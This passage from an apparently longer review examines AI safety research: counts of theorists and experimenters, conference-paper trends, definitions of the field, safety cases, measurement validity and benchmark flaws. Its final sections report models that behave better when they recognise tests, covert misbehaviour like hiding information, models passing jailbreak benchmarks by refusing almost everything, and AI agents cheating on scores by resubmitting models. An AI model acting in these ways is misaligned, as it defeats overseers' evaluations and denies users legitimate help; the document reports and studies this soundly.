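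The count of theorists also depends on how McAleese labels organisations. Timaeus (8 FTEs) applies a branch of mathematical statistics to the way neural networks develop during training, and Simplex (2) studies the geometry of what they represent, but McAleese lists both under interpretability. Three other entries also do largely theoretical work under other labels: Vincent Conitzer's game theory group (8), a programme on provably safe AI (1) and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI (1). Including all five brings theory to 32 FTEs in 2025, or 5 per cent. An equally generous count for 2020 would add the Future of Humanity Institute, which McAleese labels miscellaneous, and give 22 FTEs, or 14 per cent. On these broader definitions, theorists' share fell by more than half even though their number grew by nearly 50 per cent.

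When an organisation closes, McAleese's list also loses people who may still be working. Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat belonged to MIRI's agent foundations team, and Arb Research lists new theoretical work by both in 2025. John Wentworth, whose complaint about streetlighting started much of the recent argument, is not on McAleese's list, although he too published theory that year.

Other critics thought the whole field was larger than McAleese's total. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. The researcher also estimated the centre's own technical staff at 18 FTEs, where McAleese had 10. Another reader noticed that his revisions kept raising the totals for past years, and inferred that the true current total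 might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than his figure. McAleese replied that part of the increase came from his new assumption about constant staff. Theory's share would be nearer 1 per cent than 2 if the field has 900 to 1,200 people and none of the missing ones are theorists, but some of them probably are, since universities employ many people who prove theorems.

Theory also shrank relative to work outside technical research. McAleese estimates that policy, governance and advocacy groups had about 500 FTEs in 2025, compared with 100 in his 2022 estimate. He lists MIRI among these groups too, with 5 people working on advocacy.

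### Conference papers

Changes over time are easier to trace through papers than through staff numbers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva was studying whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, so the figures on theory are a by-product, and Silva had no obvious stake in the dispute between theorists and experimenters.

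An AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. Safety here means research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. The model put unclear cases in safety or ethics. A second model reread the 3,172 possible safety papers, kept the 2,182 in which safety was at least as important as any other aim, and gave each a main topic. The topic counts in the table below are calculated from Silva's percentages.

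| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| Interpretability and other work on understanding models | 19 (55.9%) | 417 (32.5%) |
| Attacks, defences, training for good behaviour and tests for risk | 6 (18%) | about 770 (60%) |

Silva's statement that agent foundations "almost disappeared" is true only of its share of the field. The conferences accepted 37 such papers in six years, which leaves an average of about six a year for 2021 to 2024. Theorists published at roughly the same slow rate throughout, while the rest of the field grew. Their share of AI research as a whole also fell a little, since these conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

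The starting point may be unreliable, because with only 34 safety papers in 2020, moving one paper into or out of agent foundations would change its share by three percentage points. When Silva had a different AI model repeat the classification on a sample, the two agreed on a paper's group of topics 85 per cent of the time, which is good for thousands of papers but leaves room for error in a group of six. Even so, theory was clearly not the majority of safety research at these conferences in 2020, since interpretability and related work had about three times as many papers. Only citations could show whether other researchers built on the theory.

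The other changes in the table may matter more to the argument about understanding. Papers that try to explain how models work fell from over half of safety research to a third, while papers that attack, restrain or test models rose from under a fifth to three-fifths. On Stokes's grid, this looks like a move from Pasteur's quadrant towards Edison's. But the topics are an imperfect guide, because a researcher who finds a jailbreak may also explain why it works. The number of papers on understanding also grew more than twentyfold, even though their share fell.

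According to Silva, 93.8 per cent of safety papers at these conferences relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores. Pure theory therefore made up at most 6.2 per cent, or about 135 papers in six years, and some of those must be policy papers or studies of people. The figure does not limit the number of papers that contain theorems, because a theorist who adds a small experiment to satisfy reviewers would count among the 93.8 per cent.

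Silva's result is affected by a narrow definition of safety, which puts learning theory under general machine learning and most work on robustness under reliability. Roytburg and Miller had earlier used a broader definition to sort papers from many of the same conferences. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers they classed as safety, and the first model had classed only 27 per cent of these as safety. A count based on their definition might include much more mathematics, though little of it would concern the nature of goals or agency.

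Silva's study also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and online forums, and agent foundations researchers often publish on forums. If a growing share of theory went to forums after 2020, the total amount of theory could have risen while the number of conference papers stayed level.

### Peer-reviewed research before 2024

A broader definition of safety gives a very different picture of the field. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added more by following references from 11 influential works. Their search closed on 1 November 2023, and they kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates.

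They call a paper applied if its conclusions rest on data, and theoretical if they come from analysis, proofs, philosophical argument, reviews of other work or untested frameworks. The largest group is applied papers that propose and test an algorithm. About 38 papers, or 10 per cent, offer an algorithm with a mathematical proof, often without testing it. The proofs typically show that an algorithm's errors stay below a limit or that a machine will stay within set constraints.

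This 10 per cent is not comparable with Silva's 1.7 per cent for agent foundations, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by method and Silva sorted them by topic. A proof that a robot arm will not hit a worker counts as theoretical in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's study, but it would not count as agent foundations in Silva's.

The papers nearest to agent foundations are in a class that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call undesirable behaviour. These papers include proofs about agents that rewrite their own code or tamper with their rewards, and work on whether an agent will let people correct it. Undesirable behaviour was the smallest of eight classes of risk. The largest, noise and outliers, covers problems such as classifying images correctly when some training labels are wrong. Theorists of agency were thus a small minority in the peer-reviewed literature even before the recent boom. But Gyevnar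 and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out the forums where much of the alignment debate takes place, so their review is weak evidence of how influential those theorists were among people worried about superintelligence.

### Estimates by research area

For its review of 2025, Arb Research's staff went through the year's alignment preprints, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, then spent about two hours on each research area. For most areas, they give a range of full-time equivalents (FTEs) and a list of notable work. They warn that they are not specialists in most of these areas.

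| Area | Estimated FTEs | Works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Attacking current models to find faults | over 100 | 57 |
| Testing what models can do | over 100 | 34 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 | 44 |
| Control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Nine areas of theory together | 14–73, without agent foundations | 65 |

The last row adds up the entries in the review's theory section, which include corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction), the formation of concepts, and ARC's attempt to explain neural networks mathematically. The true total for theory could be higher, because agent foundations itself has no staff estimate, or lower, because some people are listed in several areas. Demski, for example, is listed under both agent foundations and the study of how agents can safely build successors.

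The range is too wide to show whether theory has grown since 2020, but it suggests that McAleese's 12 is a low estimate. The 65 works also suggest that theorists were active. The review lists fewer works on attacks on models, an area with over 100 FTEs. But a listed work may be anything from a conference paper to a short post, and Arb Research admits that the review mostly captures problems on which someone could already write a paper, so it probably misses some early theoretical work.

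The review also shows how much the size of the field depends on which company staff are counted. It estimates that over 500 people, "in some sense", work on nudging models towards good behaviour during and after training. McAleese's figure for technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined is only 85 FTEs. Someone who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may count as a safety researcher, a product engineer or both. If all 500 are included, theory's share of the field is smaller still, even though the number of theorists is unchanged.

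### Money and opinion

Staff numbers probably overstate theory's share of spending, because experimenters need computing power as well as salaries. The review by Arb Research lists no funder for seven of its nine areas of theory, but lists at least one for most areas of experimental work, often an AI company. The other two areas of theory are work on guarantees that a safety method succeeds given enough resources, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, and Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents, which has several backers. A missing funder may only mean that nobody found one in two hours, so this is weak evidence that theorists are short of money.

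Funding amounts are harder to find than the names of funders. The review's list includes a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, which offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research. That total does not show how much went to theory. To measure a shift in funding, someone would have to classify individual grants over several years, as Silva classified papers, and include what companies spend on their own staff.

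Surveys of researchers could show whether theory lost prestige, which headcounts and publication counts don't measure. AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment team, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers in early 2024. Most did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence arrived, and few thought it covered the plausible approaches well. The respondents were volunteers, and AE Studio had an interest in a finding that coverage was poor, because its programme looks for neglected approaches.

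These answers predate the newest models and the incidents of 2026. They also don't show which approaches respondents thought were missing. Both a supporter of agent foundations and someone who wanted more experiments inspired by neuroscience could agree that the field was too narrow. A better way to measure prestige would be to ask researchers every few years which recent results they most admire, or which work they would advise a talented student to take up.

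### Why a steady number has several explanations

The steady number of theorists is consistent with the field simply having grown, but the selection Wentworth describes could produce the same figures. If a field has 12 theory posts and everybody stays for five years, only 12 people will have tried theory. If each person gives up after six months and somebody new takes the post, 120 people will have tried it over the same period, and at least 108 will have left. An annual headcount would be 12 in both cases.

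In Silva's data, the number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT made chatbots popular. The topics that grew included methods of training chat models and attacks on them, which suggests that a new object of study drew people in. This cannot be the whole explanation, because theory's share of McAleese's list had already more than halved between 2015 and 2020, although his assumption of constant staff makes that earlier fall uncertain.

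None of the counts follows individuals, so they can't show how many experimenters used to be theorists. A historian could find out by listing everyone who held a grant or a training programme place in alignment theory in, say, 2020, and looking up what they do now. If most had moved to experiments, the historian could then ask them why.

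## Studies of the boundaries of AI safety as a discipline

How small theory's share looks in these counts depends partly on how the person counting defines AI safety. Researchers from at least seven disciplines now work on the subject, and they have different ideas of what a good result is.

| Discipline | What it brings to AI safety | Usual test of good work |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Experiments on trained models | The method scores better than earlier ones |
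| Security | Models of what an attacker wants, knows and can do | The specified attacker fails |
| Safety engineering | Analysis of hazards, safety cases | A sceptical reviewer accepts that the remaining risk is tolerable |
| Philosophy | Arguments about goals, agency and values | The argument survives objections |
| Economics | Models of incentives and cooperation | The result follows from plausible assumptions, or fits data |
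| Law | Rules on liability and licensing | A court or regulator could apply the rule |
| Psychology | Theory of measurement | The test measures the property it claims to measure |

Researchers also disagree about which of these disciplines are newcomers to AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose theoretical concerns machine learning researchers later turned into technical problems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh trace it to systems engineering, the practical tradition that made aircraft and nuclear plants safer, which would make theorists of superintelligence the newcomers. Gieryn's work on scientific boundaries suggests that the choice of history matters because people who can claim a field's founders as their own have a stronger claim to say what belongs in it.

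### Broad and narrow definitions

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare how AI safety researchers define their field with how they use the term in practice. They think most researchers would agree that AI safety means preventing or reducing harm from AI. But they quote forum introductions, research agendas and reference works that use the term more narrowly. Wikipedia's article, for example, begins with harm in general, then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower usage the Catastrophic Conception. Under another narrow usage, the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering and includes only work that uses engineers' methods. This would exclude much of the field's theory, including Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources. The examples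 show that both usages exist, but not how common either is.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then look for the best definition of AI safety, one that explains why the field's recognised projects belong together and helps to reduce harm. They argue that catastrophic risk cannot unite these projects, because most technical work studies existing models and applies to many kinds of harm. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contains.

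On reducing harm, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The broad community supports whatever will prevent the most harm, while the other two rule out some projects in advance. If work on catastrophes is the most valuable, the broad community will choose it anyway.

This argument assumes that the broad community can tell which projects will prevent the most harm. Nobody can yet do so for research on superintelligence, and funders who cannot judge merit will probably favour projects on present harms, which have more visible results. A narrow definition can protect research whose benefits are distant from having to compete with those projects, and it gives reviewers one question to ask of every project. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that work on catastrophes has no more merit than other work. Anyone who thinks it has more could reasonably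 expect a merged field to spend too little on it.

Their best point against the narrow definition, the Catastrophic Conception, is that in practice it sorts researchers by what they already believe. Two papers might report the same experiments on a current model, but if only one adds that the lessons will carry over to more powerful systems, only that one counts as AI safety. A narrow field could avoid this by asking for evidence that lessons carry over, but such evidence is hard to get before the more powerful systems exist.

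Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also raise three practical objections to defining the field by existential risk. This definition may keep out people who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what safety researchers do, and lead people who doubt the arguments about existential risk to oppose safety measures in general. They do not want existential risk dropped from the field. Their evidence is that the peer-reviewed papers they collected fall into groups resembling older engineering subjects, such as control theory, reliability and computer security. But "robust" was among their search terms, so they were bound to find many reliability papers. The review shows that this research exists, but not whether the people who do it think of themselves as AI safety researchers. It also does not test the three objections, which are predictions about how people will react.

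### A community with its own institutions

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, studied the people who hold the narrower view by examining web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its recruitment and research support each other, and its members take its ideas into companies, universities and government. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on this account and holds that the culture drives much of today's AI research and policymaking.

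The forums have their own form of review. Many alignment researchers use LessWrong, where, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, moderators check every newcomer's first contribution. Readers then vote on posts, and some readers' votes count for more than others'. Like peer reviewers, these moderators and readers weigh many qualities at once, but they come from one community.

Ahmed and colleagues studied places where members of this community are most likely to resemble one another, and did not set out to compare the community with others. A study of university laboratories or security researchers might have found a different culture. People on the forums they studied share values but still disagree about methods, as in the arguments there over Wentworth's post and Google DeepMind's change of direction.

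Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* examines the drawbacks of the field's separation from academia. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability avoid the established venues and therefore reinvent existing methods. One research team fears that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language some 50 years ago. Those scientists wanted to succeed and read too much into the apes' behavior. The field has also given up some of the public trust that comes with peer review and academic training.

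Transformer's interviewees defend the arrangement mainly because it is fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair said that when he was recruiting for Dovetail, he found acquaintances much easier to assess than strangers. David Krueger, an AI professor who has criticised the arrangement, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

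Speed is a good reason to skip a conference when a paper concerns a model that its maker will soon replace. It is a weaker reason for theorists, because a new model does not make a theorem about agents out of date. A better reason for theorists may be that forum readers will discuss ideas that come without experiments. But theory groups such as Dovetail may miss mathematicians who could help if they recruit mainly through acquaintances.

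The community also shares donors. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had little to gain by raising the subject. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up programmes. If so, the field now depends less on a few like-minded donors, but theorists must persuade officials as well.

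### Safety and ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and poor working conditions, and usually publish at their own conferences. A broad definition of safety would include much of their work. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how separate ethics researchers are from safety researchers, based on papers in both fields from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two people in the same group, whereas random pairing between groups of similar size would give about half.

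Part of this gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classified each paper by the safety and ethics keywords it contained, and each author by the keywords in their papers. Co-authors share their paper's keywords, so they are likely to be placed on the same side. The study's statistical tests do not correct for this, because they shuffle the labels or the links only after the labelling is done. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both lists and so did not belong exclusively to either side.

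Another of their measures avoids the problem by labelling papers and linking those that share an author. On this measure, 71.2 per cent of links joined papers on the same side, so the division is milder. They also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides. The figure was still 53 per cent when the labels were randomly shuffled, so most of this effect comes from a few people having many co-authors. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the link between safety and ethics is especially fragile.

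AI safety and AI ethics researchers overlap more in their subjects than in their co-authors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, about half from each field. They found that safety papers had been moving closer to the typical ethics paper, with less movement the other way. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. Their safety collection also includes papers from governance institutes. If these institutes now publish more, the average safety paper would look more like an ethics paper even if no technical researcher had changed subject.

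AI ethics and AI safety each have methods that the other lacks. Ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor models' written reasoning, a method that was absent from the ethics papers. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, but ethics researchers mostly want to hold somebody accountable after a failure, whereas safety researchers want to prevent it. A merged field would gain methods and critics, but its researchers would still have to decide which of these purposes an explanation should serve.

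### Safety cases from engineering

Researchers who borrow a method from another discipline can also adopt that discipline's standards. Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025) warn sociologists who borrow from computer science about this in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*. Their reanalysis of 238,892 college admissions essays found that newer language-processing methods did not meaningfully improve on older ones. A sociologist who picks a method because it tops a benchmark has accepted computer scientists' idea of a good method, which may not suit the question. AI safety has borrowed methods in the other direction, from disciplines whose researchers distrust a score on its own.

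A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of cars, medical systems and tall buildings later adopted them. Engineers start with a claim such as "this aircraft control system is acceptably safe". They divide it into smaller claims about components and operating conditions, and support each one with evidence such as a proof or a test result.

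AI companies could previously point to the tests they had run or the standards they had met. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says this is not enough, because a safety case must reach a conclusion about the outcome, that the system is safe enough, and explain why the evidence supports it. Suppose a company claims that its new model cannot give an amateur serious help in attacking a power grid. It would have to argue that:

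1. such an attack requires certain skills;
2. its tests cover those skills;
3. the testers got the best performance out of the model that an attacker could;
4. nothing a user could add after release would change the result.

A low test score supports the conclusion only if all four claims hold. The company has to defend each claim, whereas before it might have published the score and left critics to find the gaps.

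Safety cases in engineering relied on conditions that AI does not meet. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers design an aircraft to a specification and can list the ways its parts may fail, whereas AI developers train a model and find out afterwards what it can do. A supplier may also update the model after another company has built a product on it and had the product approved. Developers often argue that a system is no worse than the one it replaces, although nobody may ever have certified the old system. AI safety has thus adopted the engineers' form of proof without the knowledge of components that made it strong. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety cases for AI must rely less on deduction and more on statistics and comparison.

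Even a weaker safety case can be useful, because a company has to write down its assumptions to make one. Anyone writing a safety case for the 2026 tests in which Claude models reached real computer systems would have had to state that the models could not reach the internet and give evidence for it, and they could have checked the connection without a theory of agency.

Theory becomes more important as models improve. Once a model is able to cause serious harm, the company can no longer base its safety argument on inability and must argue that the model will not cause such harm. That argument needs premises about how training shapes a system's goals and whether good behaviour in tests will continue elsewhere. Agent foundations researchers work on related questions, so safety cases could give them an audience that badly needs their results. Safety cases could also reduce demand for this research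 if regulators accept a record of good behaviour in place of an explanation.

### Construct validity from psychology

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety or extraversion directly, so they have long worried about whether their tests measure anything real. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to find out. As *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) describes it, researchers use theory to predict what the property should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be, then check whether test scores fit those predictions. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of predictions a nomological network. A test whose scores fit the network has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is said to measure.

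According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), computer scientists tend to ask whether a system meets an existing metric, while social scientists ask whether the metric captures the concept. By the computer scientists' usual standard, a benchmark for honesty is sound if its questions have correct answers, the model has not seen them before and a second run gives much the same score. A psychologist would accept all this and still ask whether the benchmark measures honesty.

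*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides the psychologist's question, whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, into parts. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, so an honesty test that asked only factual questions and left out flattery would fall short. Criterion validity is whether scores match some outside sign of the property, such as how often the model misleads real users. The remaining evidence comes from comparing tests. If, to use invented figures, models' scores on the honesty test correlated at 0.9 with their scores on general knowledge but at only 0.2 with those on another honesty test, the first test would probably be measuring mostly knowledge, however reliable its scores were.

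The same reasoning applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave and report how often they succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of a tester who uses an American idea of toxic speech to judge a system meant for Britain. The tester may count every response correctly and still get a misleading rate. Another position paper, on measurement (2025), adds that researchers should separate disputes about what a concept means from disputes about whether a test captures it, since two people who disagree about a model's "safety" score may mean different things by safety.

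Researchers cannot apply concepts from psychology to AI unchanged. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), an early proposal, suggests that a test of emotional intelligence for AI should leave out awareness of one's own emotions, which is central to the human version. Psychometric methods have also not spread far in practice. *Measurement Without Validity* reports that AI evaluators still give construct validity limited attention. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) states that nobody has yet produced a formal model of language models' abilities that properly combines the social and computer sciences.

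Cronbach and Meehl's method also depends on theory. To test whether a model has a long-term goal, a researcher must first say what having one would imply, for instance that the model will return to the same aim after an interruption. Psychologists have a theory of measurement but no theory of what a goal is in a machine. Agent foundations could provide one, though it is not the only possible source. Psychologists also use patterns in test scores to form hypotheses about which properties exist.

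### Newcomers and core theory

Safety engineers and psychologists have therefore not displaced core theory, and their methods leave gaps that it might fill. They have also not supplied a replacement, because a theory of sound argument or measurement does not explain how an AI system comes to have goals.

Other outsiders bring theory about agents. Economists have models of how agents respond to incentives, and philosophers have written about whether rational agents would seek power or accept correction. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 comparison, papers from both safety and ethics drew on decision theory, the study of rational choice. This theory could add to the field's core or replace MIRI's questions there. In the second case, other theory, rather than applied work, would have displaced MIRI's programme, as happened to Hull's theory of learning in psychology.

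Machine learning researchers are more likely to displace theory, because they have the kind of agreement that Pfeffer thought gave a group an advantage, and they control most of the conferences, jobs and computing power. The other disciplines in the table have no shared standard of good work that they could use to oppose them. A broad definition of AI safety would let theorists stay in the field, but it would not protect them if reviewers expected every paper to report an experiment.

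## Measurements of how well AI safety research is evaluated

Reviewers who expect an experiment usually expect a score too, but AI safety has no agreed theory for deriving one. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins for safety, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. This practice comes from the rest of AI research, where it dates from the speech-recognition contests of the 1980s. Since 2024, several groups have tried to determine how well these scores reflect safety.

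Calibration shows how a score can improve while the property it stands for gets worse. A well-calibrated model that claims to be 70 per cent sure is right about 70 per cent of the time, so people know when to distrust it. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If a model always states confidence c and is right in a share a of cases, its Brier score is

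(a − c)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is the calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model that always outputs 70 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A model that always outputs 99 per cent confidence and is right 95 per cent of the time scores 0.0016 + 0.0475, or about 0.05. The second model has a much better (lower) score, although it is overconfident and the first is perfectly calibrated.

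Real models show the same effect. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that ranking language models by Brier score gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. Calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score can still fairly compare two calibration techniques on one model, but it is a mistake to use it to compare different models.

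*The Benchmarking Epistemology* offers a general way to spot such mistakes by writing down every assumption between a score and the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose a model resists 95 per cent of the attacks in a jailbreak benchmark. If the attacks are numerous, fairly sampled and absent from its training, researchers can infer statistically that it would resist about 95 per cent of new attacks of the same kind. They need results from other tests to conclude that it would resist other kinds, and to conclude that it is safe they also need an account of what safety includes, which an unsettled field lacks.

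### Safety scores and general ability

*Safetywashing* asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the results on a common scale, and calculated the weighted sum on which the models differed most. They used this sum, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results, as each model's capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on capability and on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

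| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Success at scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to attack | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Lack of social bias | −0.37 |
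| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks were at least as closely correlated with general ability as ordinary capability tests were. About half of all the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

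A high correlation suggests that the property will improve as models grow, so safety researchers might do more good elsewhere, even if the property is important. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since one that gave random scores would have a correlation of about zero with everything.

Those models are now old, but a larger study has found related problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and checked whether benchmarks on the same subject ranked the models similarly. The safety benchmarks often ranked them differently. Correlations alone cannot show whether some of the benchmarks are bad or whether a word such as "bias" covers several properties that each deserve a test.

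Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. It is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had already warned about the half of BBQ in which the text states the answer, because scores on that half had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format, such as multiple choice, sometimes affected the ranking more than its subject did. They left out tasks that take more than one exchange, so their findings may not apply to tests of agents.

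### Reviews of benchmark validity

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, examines how researchers build benchmarks for language models. The team searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced such a benchmark. The most common fault was comparing results without a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty. Only 16 per cent of the articles used either, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance. About half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, 48 per cent used a contested definition, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example from alignment.

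About 12 per cent of the tests took their questions entirely from material that was easy to get. This can bias a test in ways its makers do not notice. For example, exams designed to be taken without a calculator use small, easy numbers, so a model may do well on them and still fail at arithmetic with larger ones.

Only about 8 per cent of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so these figures mostly describe tests of ability. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

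*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies published between 2014 and 2024. It describes nine kinds of problem, including poor documentation, test questions that leak into training data, and companies that game the results. The studies were chosen because they criticise benchmarks, so the review cannot show how common each problem is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines 210 safety benchmarks and also finds serious shortcomings. It recommends that designers use engineers' risk management methods and disclose what their tests cannot measure.

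Benchmark designers could correct some of these faults without new theory, for instance by reporting uncertainty. Contested definitions are harder to fix, because picking one definition of harmlessness makes the test clearer but does not show that the definition is right.

### Models that recognise tests

A well-designed benchmark can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that they had tried to train OpenAI's o3 model not to misbehave covertly, for example by hiding information from its users. The rate of covert misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often included remarks that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced misbehaviour. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

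Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggests that tests can overstate how well a model behaves, since the model misbehaved more once researchers suppressed its apparent recognition of tests. Adding more questions would not solve this problem, because a model that behaves well only in tests would get a perfect score however many questions there were.

Some researchers now guard against training methods that, as a side effect, make models more aware of being tested. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) rejected any such method for training their larger models. This safeguard works only to the extent that researchers can detect the awareness.

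### AI agents on problems with scores

Chen and colleagues' main experiment tested whether AI agents could do alignment research when they had a score to improve. They chose ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception, flattery, giving in to jailbreaks and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small open model, ran the training for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could read one another's results.

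On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 would get 0.25. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks, so a method that brought no improvement on at least one benchmark got zero overall. For example, with improvements of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the ordinary average would be 0.53 but the geometric mean would be 0. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general ability.

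For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the longer conversations with an automated auditor.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research proposed ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

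Using several benchmarks turned out to be essential. When one team of agents had a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is reading, the winning method achieved 71 per cent of the possible improvement on that benchmark. It achieved only 2 per cent on a second benchmark and −12 per cent on a third, where the model did worse than before training. Models could also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing almost everything. A separate check rejected models that complied with as few as 6 per cent of harmless requests.

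Even with several benchmarks, gains beyond the middle of the rankings may have added little safety. When the automated auditor tested for deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than a mid-ranked one, although both were much safer than the worst. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two failures, and treat this as an open question.

A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of these 39 was among the methods reported as the best, but the number of cases the monitor missed is unknown.

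### AI agents on open questions

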